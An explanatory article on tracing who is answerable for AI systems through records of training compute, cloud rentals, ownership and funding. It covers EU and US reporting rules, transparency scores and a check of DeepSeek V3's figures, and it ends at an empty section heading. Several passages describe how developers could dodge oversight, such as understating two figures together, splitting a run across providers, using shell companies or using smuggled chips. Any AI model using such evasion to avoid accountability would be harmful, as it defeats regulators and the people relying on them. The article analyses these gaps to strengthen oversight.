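# Tracing responsibility for AI systems through records of compute, ownership and funding

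## What is being traced, and why compute and money might show who is answerable

Tracing responsibility for an AI system means using records of the computing power and money behind it to find the people who should answer for it. The model itself is hard to place, because anyone with a copy can make another, rename it and run it in a different country. But the chips that trained it are in a building that draws electricity, and somebody bought or rented them. Cloud companies keep records of their customers, banks keep records of payments, and company registers list owners. How far an investigator can get from a model, or from harm it caused, depends on what each record contains and whether one leads to the next.

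### How an AI system uses compute

Most current AI systems are built on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer feeds the network a huge body of text or images, cut into small pieces called tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the network's predictions. Inference is the use of the trained network, such as when a chatbot replies to a question. "Compute" means the processing work that training or inference takes, or the capacity to do it.

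According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip), but a few GPUs can run the model afterwards. Serving many users takes far more than a few. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has around one billion users, and inference (running trained models) took roughly half of its compute in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by the research group Epoch AI (2026). Research and training took the rest.

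Chips in such numbers need a data centre, an industrial building with its own large power supply and cooling. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Few developers own such buildings. Most rent from a compute provider, usually a cloud company, which gives the customer an account and remote access to the machines, and sends a bill. Epoch AI found that even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

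The size of a training run has a standard unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on non-whole numbers. For the language models in wide use, a short formula gives the total:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of six. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more per parameter. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens are counted each time.

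DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, makes a good worked case. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, gave it 1.6 trillion parameters, but the model uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, and only those enter the sum. With 33 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

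This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage, and not the later rounds in which DeepSeek refined the model. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would give $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about 33 times too much. For comparison, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over $10^{26}$ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

The formula can also be used to estimate the number of training tokens from compute and model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with 405 billion parameters, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. So a developer who misstates one of the three figures has to misstate another to keep them consistent.

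A second method of calculating the same total matters more for tracing. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. For ImageGPT, an early image model, Epoch AI multiplies 2,500 chip-days by $125 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second and 30% use to get about $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The developer may be the only one who knows the number of parameters and tokens, but the owner of the machines also knows how many chips ran and for how long, which gives an outsider something to check the developer's account against. Epoch AI treats its best-documented estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, and those that rest on guesswork, such as its figure for GPT-4, to within a factor of 31.

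### From an act to the people behind it

An investigator who wants to get from an AI system to a person has to pass through five steps:

1. the model, or the harmful act in which a model played a part;
2. the computing run behind it;
3. the machines that carried out the run;
4. the account holder who rented those machines, or the company that owns them;
5. whoever decided on the run, paid for it or profited from it.

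Suppose someone breaks into a hospital's network and investigators conclude that a language model carried out much of the attack. To find the person who used the model, they must connect the break-in to a particular inference run, the run to servers in a data centre, the servers to a customer's account, and the account to a person, who may have opened it through a shell company. To find who developed the model, they must trace its training run, which may have taken place a year earlier, on another continent and at another company's expense. If the intruder downloaded a free model, tracing the training run will correctly identify the developer, who is the wrong party to hold answerable for the break-in.

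Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, as Sastry and colleagues point out. That would require the owner to monitor its machines and report on them. Knowing who owns the chips also does not show who uses them. Google's chips, for example, serve its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, the rest of the company and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

Even at the last step, different companies can make the decisions, pay the costs and take the profits. Anthropic and OpenAI both reach some customers through other companies' products. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic books all the revenue from those sales, pays for the computing capacity and also gives the other companies a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the compute. Tracing who paid for the compute would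 therefore identify the developer in Anthropic's case and the reseller in OpenAI's, though the services are similar. The developer may also have no operational control over the machines used.

The purpose of a record determines how much of the chain has to hold. Finding an unknown party requires the whole chain. For example, Sastry and colleagues suggest that once someone has matched a harmful output to a model, regulators could work with compute providers to shut the system down and identify who deployed it. Checking a known party's claim is much easier. If a company states how large its training run was, a single independent record of chip-hours can confirm or contradict it. Deterrence requires even less, because developers have a reason to behave if they merely believe the records would lead back to them.

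"Answerable" can mean responsible, accountable or liable. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the OECD's principles for AI, ties responsibility to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. It describes accountability as the expectation that an actor will make sure a system works properly, explain its decisions and put things right after a bad result. Liability means adverse legal consequences. If a cloud company's customer trains a model for fraud, the company's machines contributed to the outcome, the customer is the one expected to explain it, and a court may hold either, both or neither liable.

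Records of compute, ownership and funding mostly help establish the causal part of responsibility. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes accountability as requiring identifiable actors, a forum that can question them and the possibility of consequences, all supported by records. A payment trail can identify the actor and provide some material for the questions, but it can't provide the forum.

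A trace may also identify too many actors. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) discusses what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands: when many people build a system, the most visible cause of a mishap is often not where people made the decision. AI makes this worse because companies build systems from one another's components. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how each firm then tends to take responsibility only for the component it directly controls. Even a perfect trace would produce a list of names, and deciding who among them is answerable requires legal and moral grounds that invoices don't provide.

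### Why compute, and how far money resembles it

The fullest case for using compute to oversee AI is still the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from universities, research institutes and OpenAI. They were mainly interested in steering AI development, but their argument also applies to tracing responsibility. They argue that compute has four properties that the other inputs to AI mostly lack.

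Compute is detectable because large runs need large buildings with conspicuous power and cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same processing time at once, whereas anyone who has read a published algorithm can use it. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The paper's ratings of the ingredients, and of the trained model they produce, are as follows.

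| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the contrast between the top and bottom rows is the reason for tracing resources. The model that does the harm is hard to detect, while the compute behind it is easier to detect.

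Money shares some of these properties. It is at least as easy to count as compute, since a payment has an amount, a date and two accounts. It is excludable in much the same way, because a bank can refuse a customer or freeze an account. But money is harder to detect. A $100 million transfer leaves no physical sign like a data centre's cooling towers, and outsiders see it only if a bank, an auditor or a court lets them. The supply of money is also less concentrated. A developer can raise funds from thousands of investors through banks in many countries, while advanced chips come from a handful of plants. Finally, once an investor's cash has mixed with other funds in a company's general account, nobody can tell which processing time it paid for.

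An invoice shows who paid, whereas a serial number leads to a rack in a data centre. Financial records can also help to locate the machines. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns Nvidia's chips starts from Nvidia's statement that its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue, then divides that sum among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' own capital spending. The method works only for chips sold openly. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, as Barnett notes, and then neither financial intelligence nor supply-chain data will show them.

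Part of the 2024 case has grown stronger because ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Fewer companies therefore hold the records a tracer needs. But these companies largely rent their computing power to others, so knowing who owns the chips does little to show who used them.

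The link between compute and capability has weakened. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At those rates, a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train today would take between $3 \times 10^{21}$ and $10^{24}$ in two years, and the lower figure is less than ImageGPT's training run used. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) or adjust a finished one (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a model can gain ability after training by using more compute on each answer, and concludes that limits on training compute remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own. Smaller runs are harder to trace because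 they leave smaller records. The spending needed to build a leading model from scratch is hard to hide, but someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model may have a compute bill like any small firm's.

### Decision provenance and four tests for a record

The idea of tracing responsibility through records is older than the interest in chips. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) applied it to data. Provenance is the documented history of where something came from and who handled it, and the paper proposed recording what went into each automated decision, which organisation supplied it, and what followed. The researchers were concerned about chains of systems with different owners. For example, a faulty sensor feeds one company's model, whose output feeds a second company's model, which then acts, and by then nobody can see where the error began. A record of the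 data's path would help identify the organisation that may be liable. It could also clear one that acted properly, which gives honest operators a reason to keep it.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes a similar demand for AI agents, systems that take actions with little supervision. Both proposals require someone to build record-keeping into the system. Records of compute and money mostly exist already, because companies need them for billing, tax and investors. That makes them easier to use, but nobody designed them to determine who was responsible.

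Singh and colleagues distinguish disclosed provenance, which an application's designers program it to report, from observed provenance, which the underlying platform captures whatever the application does. The distinction also fits AI training well, since a developer's statement about its training run is disclosed and a cloud company's meter readings are observed. They also hold that provenance records must be consistent, visible and truthful across organisations, and raise the problems of access and of how long to keep the data. Four tests for any record of compute, ownership or funding follow from these concerns.

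A cloud company's customer records don't cover firms that own their chips, and a requirement to report large runs leaves out all the small ones.

How hard a record is to falsify depends largely on who keeps it and what they stand to lose. A developer's own declaration is weak evidence against the developer. If a landlord with no stake in the matter holds a matching figure, the landlord would have to lie too for the figure to be falsified.

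To be useful for tracing, a record must connect to the next step in the chain, and many otherwise good records don't. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) finds that model cards (short public descriptions of a model) and proposed "bills of materials" for AI document single items without connecting them to one another. Similarly, the total cloud spending in a company's annual report is accurate and audited, but it can't be traced to a particular run. An invoice can be traced to a run if its account number also appears in a usage log.

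*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers already have most of the information they need to tell a training job from inference and to measure its size. Proposals for know-your-customer checks would also have them verify who the customer is. But this information doesn't help an injured person whose lawyer cannot obtain it, or a regulator in another country.

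A trail can pass these tests fairly well at every point and still fail as a whole. Between the five steps lie four links. Suppose that each holds in 80% of cases, and that they fail independently (the numbers are for illustration, since no one has measured the real rates). All four hold in

$$0.8^{4} \approx 0.41$$

or about 41% of cases. Making one link perfect raises that only to 51%. To complete the trace in 80% of cases, every link would have to hold about 95% of the time. For finding an unknown culprit, then, four fairly good records fail more often than they succeed. For deterrence 41% may be plenty: a person who expects to gain $1 million from a forbidden run, and who faces that chance of a penalty, loses on average once the penalty passes about $2.4 million.

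The assumption that links fail independently is doubtful. If each link holds 80% of the time but the failures can overlap in any pattern, the chance of a complete trace lies anywhere between 20% and 80%. It reaches 80% when the same fifth of operators escapes at every link. People who use a false name for the account are likely to be the ones who also pay through a shell company and run their jobs on smuggled chips. Investigators could then trace the other four-fifths completely, but most of those operators had no reason to hide.

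## What developers declare about their compute

A developer knows how much compute it used to train a model, so the obvious way to find out is to ask. The European Union requires developers to document this figure, and two American states use the amount of training compute to decide which companies their AI laws cover. Researchers also grade companies on what they publish, and conferences ask authors about the compute they used. Few of these requests cover who owned the machines or where they were located, which someone tracing responsibility needs to know next.

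### The file that European regulators can request

Under Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, must document, among other things, the computational resources used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. These duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). The Office can demand documents and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),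 a guide to the changes, found that it rolled back nothing already in force.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which a developer can sign as a way to comply. The Code comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The precision of each figure on the form depends on who receives it.

| | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
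| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days by type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

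The AI Office could use the figures in the first column to estimate a model's compute in two ways, from parameters and data and from chips and time, and compare the results with the declared total. However, the form has a box for total parameters but none for the number active on each token. For a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the estimate from parameters and data would therefore be about 33 times too high unless the office asked for the number of active parameters.

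Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* of the Code, the office gets information from the file only by requesting particular items. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and take only what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities must make their requests through the office. All of them must keep the information confidential, and the Code encourages companies to publish any of it but does not require them to. The Code therefore gives a person harmed by a model no way to obtain the compute figure. A regulator may still be able to get it years later, because companies must keep old versions of the file until ten years after the model went on the market.

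For tracing, the worst omission is the owner and location of the training hardware. The chip-days entry names a type of chip, such as the Nvidia A100, but the form has no field for the company that owned the chips or the data centre that housed them. The closest is the energy entry, where a developer may write "N/A" if its compute provider has not supplied the data for an estimate. The developer should then describe the kind of information it lacks, but it does not have to name the provider.

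The form is more useful for the first step of the chain, tracing a copy of a model to the company behind it. It includes the developer's legal name and, where available, evidence of authenticity such as a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. If investigators found a model on a seized server, a matching hash would identify it. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so this works only for unaltered copies.

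The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, once its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP (European Commission, 2025). Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission when the model meets this threshold or the developer learns that it will, and to supply the information that demonstrates it. The article also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets (European Union, 2024). The public should therefore learn which models are on the list, but has no right to their compute figures.

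A small difference in total training compute can decide whether any of these duties apply. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, is 3% below the threshold, and later rounds of training also count towards the total. The Code's documentation measures exempt models under a qualifying open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. If such a model stayed at $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, its developer would not need a documentation file for the AI Office under the Code. With another $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training, the developer would need the file and would also have a duty to notify. Outsiders can't tell whether a model this close to the threshold has crossed it, because even Epoch AI's best estimates are accurate only to within a factor of 3.

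### American thresholds and a lapsed reporting duty

California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations. California's law, SB 53, counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It mainly requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

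These documents don't have to include the compute total, the hardware or its location. The developer adds up its own training runs and decides whether the law covers it, and neither the state nor the public routinely sees the total. When a company publishes a report because SB 53 requires one, readers can infer that the model passed $10^{26}$ operations, but not by how much.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same $10^{26}$ definition of a frontier model. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates such a model in New York, it must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The statement covers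 the company's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It does not include the chips' owners or the compute total. The department could perhaps ask for more, since the Act gives it broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

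President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and no longer in force, would have helped anyone tracing responsibility for an AI system more than any other American rule. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including who owned and possessed the finished parameters. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

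The cluster threshold was $10^{20}$ operations per second in one data centre. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about $989 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster of H100s needed about 101,000 chips to qualify. The government would have known which companies held the largest clusters and which were training the largest models. But when a developer rented its chips, the government would still have had to work out which cluster it was using, because the order did not expressly require the developer to name the data centre. The reports were not public. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024, but had not made it final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

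### What companies and researchers publish

Companies also publish figures that no law requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much they reveal by scoring the main model of each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The team then sent the results to the companies for correction.

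Nine of the indicators concern compute. They cover:

- the compute for the final training run, and the total including research and development;
- how long the run took, and the type and number of chips;
- the compute provider;
- energy use, carbon emissions and water use;
- how the company divides its compute among teams.

On average, the companies met 26% of these indicators. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, met all nine, and DeepSeek came third with four. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney met none. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final runs. Wan and colleagues observe that developers were most secretive about the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most compute.

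Of the nine answers, the compute provider is the most likely to lead a tracer to someone else's records, and nine of the 13 companies gave it. But seven of those nine named their own cluster. Only AI21 Labs and Writer named outside providers, which between them were Amazon Web Services, Lambda Labs and Google Cloud. The index also gives credit to a developer that lacks a figure, such as the energy its rented chips consumed, if it names the company that has it. A similar rule in the European form would replace some of the "N/A" entries with the names of companies that have the missing figures.

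The trend is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reported that the average compute score rose from 17% in October 2023 to 51% in May 2024. The 2025 score is about half that, but Wan and colleagues had since changed all but nine of the 100 indicators and scored a different set of companies.

Changes in individual answers are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024, $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and then stopped disclosing it. Meta disclosed using 16,000 A100 chips for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it disclosed 7.38 million H100 chip-hours and not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues class this as a partial loss, but it is arguably a gain for estimating training compute, because the number of chips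 is no use without the time they ran.

Google told the researchers that it withholds its FLOP totals because, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, they could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. The concern about competitors has some basis, since anyone with the FLOP total and the parameter count can estimate the number of training tokens. But Google's argument is much weaker against giving the total to a regulator in confidence than against publishing it. It also gives no reason to hide who owned the machines, which Google already discloses.

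Research conferences ask authors similar questions. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, attaches a checklist to each paper. Authors state whether they have described the processors, memory and running time behind their experiments. Under the guidance, they should also say whether they used an internal cluster or a cloud provider, and whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper, for example because some runs failed. Most company disclosures leave out this last detail. The Association for Computational Linguistics uses a checklist that covers the number of parameters, the total computing budget and the infrastructure.

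For accepted papers, NeurIPS also requires authors to disclose their competing interests and the funding behind the work. These statements are public and connect named researchers to a funder. They don't give the hardware's location, and an author can answer "no" to the compute question without having the paper rejected for that alone. More importantly, the requirements apply only to papers submitted to the conference, so a company that announces a model in its own technical report doesn't have to meet them.

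### Checking DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, in December 2024, contains enough to test. According to the report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The parameters and tokens give

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

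That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. The chip-hours come to about $1.0 \times 10^{10}$ chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{1.0 \times 10^{10}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

The H800 has the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100, $989 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at about 33% of their peak, within the 30 to 50% that is typical of large runs. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is about twice as high, and the chips reached about 17% of that peak.) The report also gives the cluster's size as 2,048 chips. A cluster of that size would need about 57 days to supply 2.788 million chip-hours, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

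The claim therefore does not require unrealistic efficiency. If the parameter and token counts are right, the chips would have needed at least about 460,000 hours even at their full 8-bit speed, so a claim of 300,000 hours would have been impossible.

The check is much worse at catching a moderate understatement. If DeepSeek had really used twice the chip-hours it reported, its chips would have run at 17% of their 16-bit peak, which is inefficient but quite possible. The check also fails if the developer changes two figures together. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many chip-hours as it reported, the speed per chip would be the same. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders have no comparable way to count its training tokens.

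DeepSeek's figures for V3, even if all true, cover only the official training run. The company priced that run at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and its report excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments. IBM told Wan and colleagues that the final pre-training run for its Granite 3 8B model cost $2 million out of a total of about $10 million, while Writer's figures imply that its final run took about 80% of the total. Applied to V3, IBM's share would imply a total of about $28 million and Writer's about $7 million. Two companies are a poor basis for estimating what DeepSeek spent, but the gap between the two estimates shows that the cost of a final run is a poor guide to the total. If DeepSeek ran V3 on its own cluster, as it did its next model, R1, the rent was also hypothetical, and the $5.576 million does not show what the company paid for its chips.

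Chip-hours also don't show how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers to comply with American export rules of October 2022, and new rules a year later barred its sale to China. An H800 imported legally in August 2023 would do the same work per hour as one smuggled in a year later. DeepSeek's report gives no seller, purchase date or serial numbers, so an investigator would need other records to trace where the hardware came from.

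### When a declaration is false or missing

This check was possible only because DeepSeek published its figures. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared runs. Investigators first have to discover that an undeclared run happened, so a developer that wants to avoid attention has good reason to say nothing. Saying nothing is legal in most of the cases above, including that of OpenAI, which scored zero on compute.

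The usual reply is that developers can be held liable for the false statement itself. This argument is most convincing in Europe, where the AI Act also fines companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request from the Commission. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misrepresenting their compliance with their own frameworks, but it doesn't require them to declare a compute total that the state could test. Companies that sell shares to the public are also liable under securities law for false statements to investors.

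New York's RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on H100s working at 40% of their peak takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 1% of the cost of the smallest run the law covers.

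Any penalty also depends on someone showing that the figure is wrong, which may never happen if the AI Office doesn't request the file. The evidence would have to come from the developer's staff, who can use the office's confidential whistleblower tool, or from a company that rented out the machines and metered their use. With such evidence, even a false declaration helps an investigator, because proving it false may take far less time than proving that a model caused a particular harm.

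## Records kept by cloud providers: customers, payments and usage

A company that rents machines to an AI developer keeps its own records to bill the right customer for the right number of chip-hours and to watch for fraud and failing hardware. These records can contradict a developer's declaration. They also show who supplied the machines, which the European form leaves out.

In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked cloud companies what they knew about their customers. It found that they had no common set of data they collected before opening an account, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. The replies appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that would have set a minimum for the data collected. Other proposals would have required more thorough checks on fewer customers.

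### Checking only the largest customers

In 2023 no American law obliged a cloud company to verify who a customer was before renting it advanced chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed to change that with know-your-customer checks (KYC), a duty that banks already have to verify who they are serving. They wanted the government to know who was building the most capable models. They also wanted to close a gap in export controls: a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one. (A November 2026 export rule addresses that gap with a licence requirement that can turn on the headquarters of a customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).)

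Egan and Heim suggested checking customers whose computing jobs used at least roughly as much compute as had trained GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. GPT-4's training had cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms might justify lowering it and better defences might justify raising it.

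A provider can calculate a customer's total compute from the chip-hours on the bill, without looking at the customer's data. But nobody knows the total until the work is done, so the provider would have to keep a running count. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached it without passing the identity checks would lose access. They expect this to be rare, because anyone who needs thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team first, and most customers will either stay far below the threshold or plan from the start to exceed it.

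A customer's total compute use is a rough guide to the size of the models it trained. Because developers repeat and refine their runs, Egan and Heim note that total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run itself. Some customers would therefore exceed the threshold without training any single model that large.

For each customer above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, and record their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers. It would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for and, where relevant, find out who was subletting it. It would then watch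 for changes, such as a customer that had said it would run a finished model but seemed to be training a new one.

Most of these records would stay with the provider. Providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government, where Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department. A customer might match the profile if it was on a sanctions list, had strong ties to a country of concern, or requested far more compute than the leading models needed. Capital of unclear origin might also count, and the customer could then have to explain where its money came from or lose access.

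This division makes sense for spotting threats, but it limits what an investigator can find later. An ordinary developer with clear funding would not appear in any government file, so an investigator who started with a harmful model would first have to guess which provider to ask.

### Reading a workload from its bill

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues gave compute providers four roles. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they preserve information about customers and their use of the machines, and as verifiers, they check that information. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules.

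Heim and colleagues give three purposes for the record keeping. Aggregated figures show a government how AI is developing and who has access to compute. Customer records connect an account to a real company or person. After an incident, the records help investigators find where the fault arose and who was responsible. They want legislation especially for this last purpose, because a developer who is breaking the law may keep no adequate records of its own.

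They compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to find out what data exists.

| Data | Does the provider already have it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details: name, billing address, card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data: type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Measurements of the cluster: power, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
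| Measurements inside each machine: use of chips and memory | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content: code and training data | No | Not applicable |

Cloud providers' usage data is hard to fake, but tracing it to a person can be difficult because a dishonest customer can fake many of the personal details that would identify them.

Heim and colleagues call the measurement of a workload's size "compute accounting". In its simplest form, the provider makes the usual chip-hours estimate from its own bill. The same sum shows what a very large run looks like to a landlord. To reach $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days, with Nvidia H100s at 34% of their peak speed, a customer would need

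$$\frac{10^{26}}{(989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.34 \times (90 \times 86{,}400)} \approx 38{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

Heim and colleagues estimate the figure at around 60,000 chips, which at this speed would perform about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Any provider would notice an order of either size.

The result is an upper limit on the computation used by any one job, because the customer may have left some chips idle or trained five small models instead of one large one. Providers can make a closer estimate by measuring how heavily the chips were used, how much power they drew and how much data moved between them. Power is an imperfect measure because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

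A provider can look for patterns in usage to tell what type of work a customer ran. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The machines would exchange data with one another in regular patterns and have little contact with the outside internet, whereas a model that answers the public's questions must communicate with users constantly. Providers often already collect such measurements to tune their services.

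Software can learn to recognise the patterns. Classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which includes records of over 3,000 jobs, distinguished AI jobs of ten designs with 95% accuracy. Other researchers have classified workloads from their power draw alone. Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide what they were running.

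Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs it must report, and its classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch nine or ten of the runs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be wrong. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a phone call to the customer, but much less so if it leads to a report to the government. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, using the classifier to check the declarations, and following up on doubtful cases.

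A customer could also split a training run between four providers, using 38,000 chips for about 22 days at each and moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would then handle only about a quarter of the $10^{26}$ operations that make up the threshold. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total. A customer renting 38,000 chips can reach the threshold within three months, even if it leaves a given provider sooner.

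These measurements don't identify the model a customer trained. Finding that out, or what data the customer used, currently requires access to the customer's code and files, which providers' terms generally don't allow. The records can show that an account had enough compute between March and May to train a model of a given size. An investigator needs other evidence to connect that account to a named model, such as the developer's statement of its chip-hours and dates.

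### Two attempts to put payment on file

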